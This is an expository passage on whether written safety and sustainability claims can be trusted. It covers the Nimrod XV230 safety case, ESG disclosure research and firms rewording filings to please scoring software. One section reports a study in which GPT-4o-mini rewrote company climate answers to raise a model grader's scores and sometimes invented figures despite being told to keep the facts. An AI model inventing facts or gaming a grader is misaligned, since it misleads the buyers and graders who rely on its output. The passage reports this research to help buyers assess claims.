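Budget pressure made it harder to question the assumption. The MOD's logistics organisation was trying to cut its output costs by 20% in five years. A former senior RAF officer told the inquiry that to get ahead by 2004 you "had to be on top of your budget", whereas airworthiness had previously come first. The Review concluded that these pressures distracted the MOD from safety. It is hard to say how much they contributed to the failure, which careful reading might have prevented.

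The MOD could also have learned from the railways. In 2001, Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash reported similar problems with safety cases, such as unnecessary detail and too much reliance on outside writers. One witness, a former railway inspector, complained that audits "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened in practice.

### What the companies said in reply

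BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) acknowledged "a number of failings in our application of our internal processes and procedures". The company accepted full responsibility for them, apologised unreservedly and said it had already made improvements. The statement did not address the finding that BAE Systems had deliberately not told its customer how many hazards were unfinished, which is a more serious charge than failing to follow procedures.

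BAE Systems also said that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This is partly true, because most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling, and next most likely from a leaking coupling. But the safety case had missed the overflow risk and badly underestimated the risk from leaking couplings, so doubt about which one caused the fire is a poor defence of the safety case.

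QinetiQ at first asked for time to digest the Review. It later appointed a retired High Court judge to oversee an investigation, suspended the two employees named in the Review on full pay, and added a reporting line to all its airworthiness advisory projects (*Sir Robert Nelson to head independent review for QinetiQ*). Flight International reported that QinetiQ's chief executive, Graham Love, stood down on 29 October 2009, the day after the Review came out, but gave no reason. The Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised for the mistakes on behalf of the Ministry of Defence and the RAF.

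### From safety cases to risk cases

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that writers would start from what could go wrong instead of assuming the aircraft was safe. Each type of aircraft would have one concise risk case and one register of its risks. The armed forces or their regulator, not the manufacturer, would write the risk case, and front-line crews and engineers would play a major part.

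With these changes, crews would have known that the duct was in use throughout the flight, and a short document would have made a long list of open hazards harder to miss. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two academics whose concerns Haddon-Cave shared, suggested arguing that "the risks are controlled" and showing where more work is needed. A reader of such a document would expect to see unfinished work, and would have reason to be suspicious if there was none.

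A military team that wrote the safety case in-house would still have a reason to find its aircraft safe, because it needs the aircraft in the air. Someone else would still have to challenge the argument. Haddon-Cave wanted that person to keep asking questions such as "Can you show me?" and "Can you prove it?"

The MOD accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority and a new approach to safety cases, according to Haddon-Cave's (2009) statement welcoming its plans. But the Military Aviation Authority later found that safety cases were "all too often" just stores of evidence with no coherent argument linking it. It commissioned research into how to improve them, and the results came out in 2016. Its manual still calls them safety cases and defines them as arguments that a system "is safe", which is the assumption the new name was meant to discourage.

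NAD Group's *Remembering Nimrod XV230*, published by the MOD's procurement arm in September 2026, gives a more favourable account, describing independent scrutiny and professional challenge as part of the group's daily work. The group is describing its own practice, and its director of engineering also warned that "significant resource challenges" must not distract from safety.

### Do safety cases make anything safer?

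Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. The Military Aviation Authority says they are widely considered best practice, but stresses that a safety case reduces risk only if someone acts on its findings. These views come from people with long experience, but they are weaker evidence than a fall in accidents after an industry adopted safety cases. Even a fall would be hard to interpret if the industry had introduced other reforms at the same time.

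Senior executives told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions to safety cases were. A railway inspector said that using outside consultants to write the cases was "completely ineffective". If they were right, much of the benefit of a safety case comes from the people who run a system thinking together about its dangers, and a buyer who receives only the finished document can't tell whether this happened.

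The Nimrod case itself provides a little evidence in favour of the method. The Review concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. That judgment is counterfactual, but it is plausible because the process had already listed the duct, one of the two ingredients of the fire, as hazard H73, and nobody finished the work.

The disaster can't show how often safety cases fail. The deaths of 14 people led to a two-year inquiry, but if a safety case prompts an engineer to move a pipe and this prevents a fire, people may never hear about it.

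## Environmental reports and ESG ratings against measured conduct

Researchers can compare what thousands of companies write in their environmental reports with their toxic releases, carbon emissions, fines and loans. This provides much broader evidence than one air disaster, which can't show how often a reassuring document hides poor practice.

Companies publish much of this writing as ESG reports, which cover environmental, social and governance matters. *Transparency and the Visibility of Misconduct* (Akyildirim, Gozgor and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any measurement and communication of a firm's activities, risks and policies in these areas. An electricity company, for example, might report its carbon emissions, staff injuries and the number of women on its board. Rating agencies turn such reports and other evidence into ESG scores, which investors use much as an AI buyer might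 use a scorecard.

### Hard and soft information

In *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (2008), Clarkson, Li and colleagues studied 191 firms in the five most polluting US industries. They scored how much each firm voluntarily disclosed in its environmental and social reports, using an index based on guidelines from the Global Reporting Initiative, which sets reporting standards. Firms with better records on matters such as toxic emissions and toxic waste treatment disclosed more.

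Rotman School of Management's *Greenest Companies Disclose the Most, Says New Study* (2007), a press release about the research, distinguishes hard information, such as a comparison of a firm's performance with its industry's average, from soft information, such as a statement that the firm has an environmental policy. Any firm can write a policy, but a heavy polluter that compares itself with its industry must either report an embarrassing result or publish false numbers that somebody might check. Hard information is therefore more like one of Spence's costly signals.

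Firms that disclosed more because of bad press tended to offer soft information, and they didn't necessarily clean up. Clarkson and colleagues call this pattern "legitimization". A reader who judged firms by the length of their reports could easily mistake such a firm for a good performer. In *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, Kumar and Sieradzki (2026) summarise the 2008 result as holding only for hard information, and describe the link for narrative as ambiguous or even reversed.

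*Measuring corporate environmental performance* (2010) found the opposite pattern among 15 chemical firms. Those with the most advanced reporting and environmental management tended to release more toxic waste and comply less with environmental law. The sample is too small to settle much, and a large firm may have both more waste and more staff to write about it. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a sophisticated report on its own as evidence of good environmental conduct.

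### Banks and the polluters they lend to

Giannetti, Jasova and colleagues used ChatGPT to assess how banks discussed the sustainability of their lending in annual and sustainability reports. They then compared the results with AnaCredit, the euro area's credit register, which gives a nearly complete record of the banks' lending. They describe the findings on the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI) blog.

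Banks that wrote more about the environment tended to have better environmental ratings from outside agencies. They also had a history of lending heavily to polluting ("brown") industries. They went on to give a larger share of their loans to brown industries and a smaller share to green ones, which suggests they were not trying to change. They did not appear to charge polluters higher interest or set them stricter terms.

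The researchers found no evidence that banks with greener reports favoured polluters that showed signs of becoming cleaner, such as investment in research or a commitment to a science-based climate target. Such a preference would have supported the argument that polluters need loans to become cleaner. Those banks were instead particularly inclined to keep lending to "zombie" polluters, which were in financial trouble and had few other sources of credit. If a zombie borrower fails, the bank may lose its money, so it has a reason to keep lending regardless of its climate policy.

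The mismatch was greater for loans to small brown (polluting) borrowers, which outsiders can hardly check. An investor who tested a bank's claims against only its largest and most visible loans would have underestimated the mismatch. Safety buyers face the same risk if they test only the product a vendor chooses to demonstrate.

### Counting vague promises

Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, measured how vague companies' climate promises were. They trained a language model, ClimateBERT, on about two million paragraphs of climate-related text. It then searched 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 by the roughly 1,500 companies in the MSCI World stock index. The model separated specific commitments, which include something measurable, from vague ones, and the researchers calculated:

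cheap talk index = vague commitments ÷ all commitments

A company with ten commitments, seven of them vague, scores 0.7. The index depends only on the share of commitments that are vague, so a company with a single vague commitment scores worse (1.0) than one with 50 vague and 50 specific commitments (0.5).

Bingler and colleagues report in a blog post that climate commitments increased by nearly 20% over the decade, while vague commitments grew by almost 80% relative to specific ones. Companies that attracted negative environmental news also tended to be vaguer.

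The evidence for a link with emissions is weaker. Bingler and colleagues found no significant relationship between vagueness and growth in emissions over the whole period, but from 2017 to 2020, companies with vaguer commitments increased their total emissions faster. The total covers Scope 1 (a company's own emissions), Scope 2 (from the energy it buys) and Scope 3 (from its suppliers and customers). For Scopes 1 and 2 alone, the link was significant in only one of two versions of the analysis.

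Climate promises may have become more meaningful after the Paris Agreement of 2015, which would explain why the link appears only in the later years. The link could also be partly due to chance. In either case, vagueness is a poor guide to any one company, because the full statistical model, which also accounted for country, sector and year, explained only about 7% of the variation in total emissions growth from 2017 to 2020.

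They also looked at three climate initiatives. Climate Action 100+ is a group of investors who press particular companies to act on climate change. In the main analyses, the share of vague commitments was about 4–6 percentage points lower at the companies it targeted. The share was 3–4 points higher at companies that publicly supported the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which recommended how to report climate risks. Companies that announced targets checked by the Science Based Targets initiative showed no clear difference. These are correlations, but they suggest that companies are more specific when investors question them directly than when they publicly pledge to report well.

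Buyers can test how specific a claim is without software. "We will cut Scope 1 and 2 emissions to 40% below their 2020 level by 2030" can be proved false because it gives an amount, a starting point and a date, while "We are committed to a cleaner future" is too vague to disprove. A company that knows about the test can add a number to every promise, just as some firms choose wording to suit the software that reads their filings. But critics can later disprove a false number.

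### Two hundred European firms

Kumar and Sieradzki tried to measure the gap between talk and conduct for each firm in a sample of 200. They took 50 large firms from each of four European sectors: energy, materials, industrials and utilities. For talk, they used each firm's 2023 grade from CDP, a nonprofit that asks companies about climate change, and converted the grades into numbers from 0 to 8. For conduct, they divided Scope 1 and 2 emissions by revenue and reversed the sign, so that cleaner firms scored higher. They then expressed both as standard deviations from the sector average and calculated:

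gap = talk − conduct

If a firm's CDP grade is one standard deviation above its sector's average and its conduct is one standard deviation below, it has a gap of 2. Kumar and Sieradzki call a positive gap greenwashing and a negative one brownwashing.

The gap was 0.78 standard deviations wider for firms in a flagship stock index such as the FTSE 100. It was 0.31 standard deviations narrower for each standard deviation increase in renewable energy use, and 0.22 narrower for the same increase in the share of investment in environmental projects. Board diversity, profitability, validated climate targets and the number of analysts following the firm did not improve the model enough to stay in it.

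Kumar and Sieradzki conclude that costly commitments keep a firm's talk in line with its conduct, but part of this result may come from how they score conduct. A firm that buys renewable electricity can lower its Scope 2 emissions, which count towards the conduct score, so the gap between its talk and its conduct can shrink without any change in what it says.

A positive gap is also not necessarily greenwashing. A steelmaker that reported its high emissions fully and honestly could earn a good CDP grade and still have a large gap without misleading anyone. Because the method compares each firm with its sector's average, it would miss exaggeration that was equally common throughout a sector.

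The two researchers then replaced the CDP grade with an environmental score from the data company LSEG and repeated the analysis on the same firms. The effect of belonging to a flagship index fell from 0.78 to 0.02, while the effect of renewable energy changed little. The two versions of the gap had a correlation of only 0.54, so whether a firm appears to be greenwashing could depend on which agency's data an investor uses.

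The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how well CDP grades track emissions. If talk and conduct each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of r, the variance of the gap between them is 2 − 2r. The gap's standard deviation was 1.267, so its variance was about 1.61 and r was about 0.2. By the same method, r was about 0.13 for industrials and 0.29 for utilities. Better grades were therefore only weakly associated with lower emissions relative to revenue. If both measures followed bell curves, an investor using the grade to pick the cleaner of two firms in a sector would be right about 56% of the time.

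### Why the results conflict

Some research finds that even informal talk predicts better conduct. In *Do firms walk the climate talk?* (2022, revised 2026), Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues studied earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, at 4,921 firms from 2002 to 2024. Firms that talked about climate more than their ordinary characteristics would predict later reduced their CO2 emissions. The link was strongest for unscripted answers to questions, and for sectors with the technology to cut emissions soon. In energy and similar sectors, cuts took longer, which the researchers attribute more to slow implementation than to greenwashing.

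These studies measured different kinds of talk and different kinds of conduct:

| Study | Talk | Conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarkson and colleagues | Voluntary environmental disclosure | Toxic emissions and waste | More disclosure went with better conduct |
| Giannetti and colleagues | Emphasis on green lending | Loans to brown and green industries | More emphasis went with worse conduct |
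| Bingler and colleagues | Share of vague commitments | Growth in emissions | Vagueness went with worse conduct, but only in 2017–2020 |
| Kumar and Sieradzki | CDP grade | Emissions divided by revenue | Better grades went with slightly better conduct |
| Dzieliński and colleagues | Unexplained climate talk in earnings calls | Later cuts in CO2 | More talk went with better conduct |

The choice of measure can reverse a result even when the firms and their reports stay the same. Suppose a large steelmaker emits 10 million tonnes of CO2 a year on revenue of €10 billion, and a small one emits 2 million tonnes on €1 billion. The large firm publishes the more detailed report. It emits five times as much in total but half as much per euro of revenue, so a researcher could conclude that better reports go with worse conduct using the first measure, or with better conduct using the second. If the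 large firm's emissions were growing and the small firm's were falling, a researcher who measured growth would also find that the large firm's conduct was worse.

*The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, a critical review of earlier studies, starts from the suspicion that their findings conflict because they measured performance inconsistently. In *Quantifying firm-level greenwashing*, Lublóy, Keresztúri and Berlinger reviewed 111 studies and found that many used ESG ratings as a measure of a company's actions, while only nine used actual greenwashing incidents. Other researchers use ratings as a measure of what a company says, as Kumar and Sieradzki did with LSEG's score. If an agency bases its rating partly on what a company reports, comparing the rating with the report partly compares the company's claims with themselves.

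Emissions data can also mislead. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability Talks* cites research by Cohen and colleagues, who found that many US public firms misstated their carbon emissions. It also cites Duchin and colleagues, who found firms claiming to be sustainable after selling polluting assets to their own affiliates, though the pollution had not changed. A researcher who relied on the seller's emissions would record an improvement.

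### Ratings that followed the reports

In 2009 *Newsweek* ranked the 500 largest US firms by how green they were. Cho and colleagues (2012) compared firms' environmental disclosure and performance with their reputation scores in this ranking and their membership of the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of companies that supposedly lead on sustainability. According to Illinois State University, firms with worse environmental performance disclosed significantly more. Firms that disclosed more also had better reputation scores and were more likely to be in the index.

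ESSEC Knowledge's *CSR*, an account from Cho's business school, explains how this could happen. The fund manager that selected the index's members relied on questionnaires that companies filled in themselves and on their environmental and safety reports. Cho said the index "is only giving them an incentive to communicate better".

The explanation is plausible, since the worst polluters had the most reason to improve how they looked on paper. But the finding that worse performers disclosed more contradicts that of Clarkson and colleagues. The study also can't show that the people who gave the scores believed the reports, because some may have valued openness for its own sake.

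*Corporate Greenwashing, Firm Performance, and CEO Incentives* (2024) found a similar pattern in later data on 4,060 US firms. A firm scored high for greenwashing if its managers talked a lot about the environment on earnings calls while the media reported many environmental incidents there. Firms with higher scores later had more incidents and faced more enforcement by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Yet they received better environmental ratings from MSCI KLD, Refinitiv and Sustainalytics.

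The link with later incidents is unsurprising, because the score already counts current incidents and a firm with many this year will probably have more next year. The better ratings are more troubling, because they suggest that agencies gave more weight to the firms' green talk than to incidents reported in newspapers.

### Marks for faults and marks for merits

In *How Well do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2009) tested ratings against companies' later pollution and breaches of environmental rules. They used the research firm KLD's ratings, which were the most popular at the time and listed a company's environmental "concerns" and "strengths" separately.

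The concerns summarised past performance fairly well. Firms with more concerns also had slightly more pollution and violations in later years, and the difference was statistically significant. The strengths did not accurately predict either outcome. An investor who added the two lists together would therefore have mixed some useful information with marks that did little to predict future conduct.

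One likely reason is that a company can earn credit for a good programme by describing it well, but can't easily explain away a fine. Buyers who score safety claims could record known failures separately from promising policies, so that a long list of policies doesn't offset a poor record. This works only if outsiders can discover the failures. Otherwise it would penalise companies that admit them.

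Chatterji, Levine and Toffel also found that KLD wasn't making the best use of public data. Its customers could have had better predictions from public data alone.

### Why rating agencies disagree

An investor who distrusts one ESG rating agency can consult another, but the second may rate the same company very differently. MIT Sloan reports that ESG ratings from five prominent agencies had an average correlation of 0.61. Credit rating agencies agree far more closely, with correlations near 0.99, according to Kumar and Sieradzki.

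Disagreement limits how accurate the ratings can be. Suppose two agencies are trying to measure the same thing, are equally accurate and make independent errors. If their ratings correlate at 0.61, each correlates with the truth at √0.61, or about 0.78. If both agencies believe the same misleading report, their errors are no longer independent and each rating's correlation with the truth is lower.

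*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2019) divides the disagreement between ESG rating agencies into three parts. Differences in measurement, where agencies assess the same subject in different ways, accounted for 56%. For example, one agency might judge workplace safety by counting injuries and another by checking for a safety policy. Differences in scope, meaning which subjects an agency includes, accounted for 38%. Differences in the weight agencies give each subject accounted for only 6%, so an investor who adjusted the weights to suit their own values would still face most of the disagreement.

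They also found that an agency's overall opinion of a firm influenced the marks it gave the firm on particular subjects, which Berg (2025) calls a halo effect. A firm that impresses an analyst with its climate report might therefore get a better mark for how it treats its workers.

Berg expects the disagreement to persist because ESG ratings, unlike credit ratings, have no single measurable outcome. A credit rating can be checked against whether the borrower repays or defaults. AI safety scores have the same problem, since most of the catastrophes they concern have never happened.

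Forcing rating agencies to use one method would make their ratings agree but not necessarily make them accurate. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that it would make an imperfect measure permanent and give firms a fixed target to manipulate. Berg favours standardising the facts companies disclose, which would leave agencies free to interpret them differently. Berg, Jay and colleagues also argue that the ratings contain a signal despite the noise, but their main example is the relationship between ESG scores and stock returns, which doesn't show that the scores identify cleaner firms.

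### What investors do with green claims

Lyon and Shimshack found that the 2009 *Newsweek* ranking significantly affected the market value of the firms in it, according to Social Science Space's *Environmental Disclosure* (2012). Since the ranking's reputation scores tracked disclosure, investors may have rewarded some firms partly for what they wrote.

Investors seem less impressed by what managers say directly. Dzieliński and colleagues found that share prices fell in response to unexplained climate talk, especially in the prepared remarks of energy firms. They think investors took it as a sign of expensive changes. *Corporate Greenwashing, Firm Performance, and CEO Incentives* reports that a one-standard-deviation rise in the greenwashing score went with a share price only 0.09 percentage points lower over the five days after the call. Research by Jiang and colleagues, cited in *Demystifying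 Cheap Sustainability Talks*, found that markets barely react when companies miss their carbon targets. Such a weak reaction gives companies little reason to set honest targets.

Some claims may still be worth believing, because in the model from *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability Talks*, looking sustainable raises a firm's price but can lead to suspicion that its cash flow is weak, which can cancel the gain. The model also predicts when claims will be most informative.

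Suppose demand from sustainability-minded investors adds €4 to the share price of a firm that claims to be sustainable, and a firm's cash flow per share is equally likely to be €10 above or below average. Lower expected cash flow among firms that make the claim offsets the €4 if, for example, 40% of them have strong cash flow, compared with 60% of silent firms. If cash flow could instead be €40 above or below average, 47.5% and 52.5% would be enough, so the decision to make a claim would depend less on the firm's finances. The model predicts that when investors are less certain about cash flow, firms will talk more about sustainability and their talk will reveal more about how sustainable they are.

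Data from US earnings calls fit this prediction, though the effects are small. Firms talked more about sustainability when analysts disagreed more about their future earnings. Among the firms analysts disagreed about most, a one-standard-deviation increase in sustainability talk was associated with a 0.48% increase in holdings by investors from environmentally strict countries. Among the firms they disagreed about least, the increase was 0.12%, too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that unverifiable claims persuade investors slightly under some conditions, whether or not the claims are true.

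### When disclosure becomes mandatory

Governments and stock exchanges have increasingly required companies to publish ESG information. Akyildirim and colleagues studied what happened to misleading claims afterwards, using data on 7,939 firms in 53 countries from 2007 to 2021. They compared changes at firms in the 27 countries that introduced a requirement during that time with changes at firms not yet subject to one.

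The incident data come from RepRisk, a company that collects criticism of firms from the media and other public sources. In an average year, 3.9% of firms had at least one incident of misleading communication. After disclosure became mandatory, a firm's chance of having one rose by about 1.1 percentage points.

The increase could mean that firms misled people more often, that outsiders caught them more often, or that RepRisk changed how it recorded incidents. Akyildirim and colleagues favour the second explanation because the increase was concentrated among large firms and those that analysts followed, and in countries with stronger institutions and freer media. If firms had started to exaggerate more, they should have done so mainly where scrutiny was weak, and a change in RepRisk's methods should have affected all kinds of firms. The increase also appeared among firms that had already published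 reports voluntarily, so it didn't come only from firms writing their first one.

The new facts may not fully explain the better detection. After companies were required to publish environmental information, for example, social and governance incidents also increased. Journalists and campaigners may have paid more attention to companies once ESG reporting was in the news.

Share prices also tended to fall around the date of an incident, and they fell further once disclosure was mandatory. The extra fall was concentrated in incidents that were severe, new and widely reported, which the researchers treat as more verifiable. This is a loose measure, because a widely reported story can still be hard to check. Still, one would expect this result if mandatory figures helped investors decide which accusations to believe.

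RepRisk's incidents are public criticisms, and not all of them prove that a company said anything false. One of the paper's examples is Ryanair, which called itself "Europe's greenest and cleanest airline" and then appeared in a campaign group's list of Europe's ten biggest carbon emitters. Both descriptions could be true, because an airline that carries many passengers can emit a lot in total and still emit less per passenger than its rivals. Ryanair could have made its claim easier to judge by saying which measure it meant.

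Mandatory disclosure may also change what companies do. Akyildirim and colleagues cite studies in which EU requirements led firms to cut their carbon emissions, and one in which compulsory carbon reporting in the UK reduced greenwashing. Honesty could therefore improve while known incidents rise, as long as detection improves faster. An investor comparing countries by incident counts might wrongly conclude that those best at detecting incidents have the least honest firms.

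## Company filings written for machine readers

Companies that have to publish reports can still choose their words, and investment firms now use software to scan thousands of these filings and score how positive or negative each one is. One of the scoring rules behind this software has a known publication date, so researchers could check whether companies changed their wording afterwards. They found unusually direct evidence that companies choose words to get better scores.

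### A list of negative words

The simplest way to score a filing's tone is to divide its number of negative words by its total number of words. Researchers long used a general-purpose list of negative words from Harvard, but almost three-quarters of the words on it, such as "liability", aren't usually negative in a financial report. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list designed for finance, which includes words such as "restatement" and "misstatement". It became the leading list both in research and in software that scores tone.

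Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, tested whether companies then began avoiding the words on the new list. If companies were writing for software, those with the most software readers should have cut these words the most, and only after 2011. They would have had no new reason to cut words found only on the Harvard list.

Cao and colleagues used the download records of EDGAR, the public database of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to estimate how many of a company's readers were machines. They counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day, and they also counted known web crawlers as machines. For each new filing, they averaged the machine downloads of the company's filings over the previous four quarters. Because they used past downloads, the wording of a new filing couldn't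 affect its score for machine readership.

A machine download doesn't prove that software analysed the text, since someone might only be building an archive. But traders reacted faster to the filings of companies with more machine downloads, with the first profitable trade coming 13 to 22 seconds sooner for each standard deviation increase. Those companies also made their filings easier for software to process, for example by giving tables clear headings. Downloads by humans were not linked to how easily software could process the filings. This kind of adaptation is harmless, because clearer tables help investors and hide nothing.

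### After 2011

Suppose negative words fell from 2.0% to 1.8% of the text at companies with many machine readers, and from 2.0% to 1.9% at companies with few. The smaller fall could reflect a better economy or a general trend toward positive writing. Only the extra fall of 0.1 percentage points at companies with many machine readers would count as evidence that they were writing for machines.

After 2011, an increase of one standard deviation in machine downloads was associated with an extra fall of 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points in the share of words from the new list of negative words. That is about 5% of the average share, which implies an average of around 2%. A 50,000-word report would therefore have about 950 negative words instead of 1,000.

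Companies with more machine readers did not similarly cut their use of Harvard's negative words. In one version of the analysis they used slightly more of them, and Cao and colleagues think this is because managers replaced words on Loughran and McDonald's list with synonyms from Harvard's. Companies with many and few machine readers followed similar trends until 2011 and diverged only afterwards. A draft of Loughran and McDonald's paper had been public since 2009, so a few companies may have reacted early, but that would make the measured change smaller than the real one.

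Companies may have used fewer of the new list's words simply because they had less bad news to report as they recovered from the financial crisis. Among words that appeared only on that list, "restatement", "declined" and "misstatement" had some of the largest percentage falls between 2004–2010 and 2012–2016, and a company that stops misstating its accounts has less need of such words. The result held when the researchers accounted for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives. They couldn't account for every kind of bad news, but improving conditions alone would not explain why the fall was concentrated in the new list's words at companies whose filings were read most by software.

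The study doesn't show that these companies lied. A manager who swaps one word for a milder synonym may leave a human reader just as well informed, while the program records a better tone. The study also can't show what managers intended, although Luke Ellis, who was chief executive of the hedge fund company Man Group, said openly that he had been coached to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up.

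### Who held back, and what the score lost

Cao and colleagues found that companies about to raise money cut the listed words more, while companies in the quarter of industries with the highest risk of lawsuits cut them less. Spence's theory of signalling would predict this, and it suggests that buyers can expect more candour in documents that could be used against the writer in court than in brochures.

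The word count predicted share returns less well after 2011. Companies may have made it less informative by changing how they wrote their filings, but investors may also have traded on the published finding until doing so was no longer profitable. Published trading signals often fade this way, so the decline is only modest evidence that gaming damaged the measure.

Loughran and McDonald had also published other lists, including one of "weak modal" words, which are hedges such as "may" and "might". After 2011, companies with more machine readers cut back on these words as well. The same words appear in the discretionary language that SaferAI marks down in AI companies' safety frameworks, and AI companies might cut them too if buyers relied on a scorer that counted hedges. This would be an improvement if they replaced "may pause" with "will pause". But a company could also delete the whole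 commitment, and a program that only counts hedges would give it a better score for doing so.

### From word lists to language models

A word list is easy to game because anyone can read it. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that accounts for how words fit together in a sentence, so a writer can't fool it just by swapping a listed word for an unlisted one. Cao and colleagues found that companies adapted anyway. Compared with other companies, those with more shareholders likely to use AI reduced the share of sentences that BERT rated negative in the section where management discusses the year's results.

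This test is weaker than the one on the word list. The data ended in 2019 and the researchers left out 2018, so they had only one year of filings after BERT's release. The download records had stopped in 2017, so the researchers also had to use job advertisements and the supply of technical graduates in each shareholder's home state to infer which shareholders used AI.

Managers may also adapt their voices. On earnings calls from 2010 to 2016, managers whose companies had more machine readers sounded more positive to speech-analysis software, even after the researchers accounted for whether earnings had beaten forecasts. This analysis had no before-and-after comparison, so some of these managers may simply have been more cheerful.

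Today's language models can follow an argument and apply a marking scheme, which makes them more attractive as graders. In *Judging It, Washing It*, Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini grade the answers that 1,416 European companies gave CDP in 2022 about their emissions targets and progress. The model either rated each answer from 1 to 5, or compared it with 24 others and calculated how often it would win. Both methods tended to give higher scores to the 147 companies on CDP's "A List" of climate leaders.

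The researchers then asked the same model to make the answers of 100 companies that weren't on the A List sound greener. One version had to keep the facts and the length, another only the facts, and a third had no limits. The table shows the new scores and the remaining gap to A-List companies' scores, as a percentage of the whole scale.

| Version of the answers | Average rating (1 to 5) | Gap to A List, ratings | Average win rate | Gap to A List, comparisons |
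|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.96 | 17% | 48.2% | 24% |
| Reworded, same facts and length | 3.20 | 11% | 50.8% | 18% |
| Same facts, any length | 3.52 | 3% | 58.7% | 11% |
| No limits | 3.59 | 2% | 61.8% | 8% |

Most of the gain came when the model could write more, although the grader had instructions to ignore length. The longer answers added vague plans and phrases such as "environmental stewardship". Some also contained invented figures, despite the instruction to keep the facts, so padding alone probably raised scores less than the table suggests. Letting the model invent results openly then raised scores surprisingly little.

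Chuang and colleagues call the grader "quite robust" when the rewritten answers keep to the facts. That is fair for individual scores, since no answer rose from a 1 to a 4 even when the rewriting had no limits. But buyers use scores to tell good companies from the rest, and small gains made that much harder because weak answers improved most and few rewritten answers scored above about 4. In the ratings, longer answers closed more than four-fifths of the gap between ordinary companies and climate leaders.

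Comparing answers in pairs was the better defence. It started with a wider gap and kept nearly half of it when the rewritten answers could be any length. A buyer with a few dozen bids could use this method cheaply, though it would still favour the vendor with the most polished text. A word limit might help more, since comparing in pairs kept three-quarters of the gap when the rewritten answers had to stay the same length.

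The experiment used one small model from 2024, and padding may affect newer models less. The same model wrote and graded the answers, which may have inflated the gains if it grades its own style more highly, as ChatGPT seemed to when it marked Dutch students' cover letters. The A List is CDP's judgment of what companies report, so the test can't show whether either method identifies companies that really cut their emissions.

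A better model won't solve the problem of invented facts. One original answer described a plan to cut the use of refrigeration gas by 25%. In the version with no limits, the company had already achieved a 10% cut. No grader, human or machine, could tell that this was false without the company's gas purchase records or a meter reading.

AI-written text isn't a reliable sign that a company is being misleading. *More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, found that AI-generated language was more positive and more sophisticated but did not appear to help managers mislead investors. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead tended to use less of it. A buyer who marked down every answer that sounded machine-written could therefore penalise honest companies.

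### Claims about AI itself

Companies now also want to mention AI. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that 12.97% of companies mentioned it in their US annual reports in 2020 and 50.60% did in 2024. The figures depend on what researchers count. Mirova's *Information in Disclosing Emerging Technologies, Evidence from AI Disclosure* summarises a study which found that 20.02% of US public companies made voluntary AI disclosures in 2023, while 34.90% of annual reports mentioned AI that year.

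In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, Karasan (2026) asked how much of this talk describes AI that a company is using. The study covered 33,064 filings by companies that were in the S&P 500 at some point between 2017 and 2025. Karasan used a language model to sort 26,279 passages about AI, then corrected the totals using a human audit of 1,000 of them. A passage counted as "operational" only if it said the company was already using a named technology for a named task. "We use machine learning to route customer requests" would qualify, but a plan to build such a system would not.

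Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, passages about AI became 6.3 times as common per filing. Operational passages became only 3.3 times as common, so their share fell from 25.76% to 13.45%. Most of the extra text was general or unclear, and little of it described plans or trials. An investor who counted mentions of AI would have thought companies' reported use had grown almost twice as fast as it had.

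The fall in the operational share isn't evidence of deception. A company that warns investors about competition from AI gives them useful information even if it reports no AI use of its own. Karasan also measured only what companies wrote, so an operational passage could be false, and a company that didn't mention AI could be using it heavily.

Other researchers have compared companies' AI talk with their hiring or investment in AI, and Karasan cites two studies that found a mismatch. According to *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026), two other studies found that talk and activity differed by more than a set threshold in 12–15% of cases in Chinese markets. Such rates depend on the threshold the researchers chose. Hiring is also an imperfect check, because a company that buys its AI from a supplier may use it regularly without employing any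 AI specialists.

Regulators can check individual claims more directly. In March 2024 the SEC announced its first "AI washing" settlements, in which two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000. Delphia had said publicly that it used clients' data to improve its AI's investment picks, but the SEC found that it didn't have the AI capabilities it claimed. The SEC also found that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Neither company admitted or denied the findings.

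These cases and studies concern whether companies use AI and what it can do, not whether it is safe. A regulator can settle a claim like Delphia's by finding out whether the software exists. A claim that a company tests its models "rigorously" is harder to settle, because the tests may exist and still be poor.

No published study seems to have tested whether investors can tell true AI safety disclosures from false ones. The closest is *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, which examines the AI risks that companies describe in their annual reports. But an investor would struggle to judge a company's practice from those descriptions. A company might describe many risks because its engineers have studied them, or because its lawyers want to be able to say later that it warned shareholders.

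## Third-party certificates and audits

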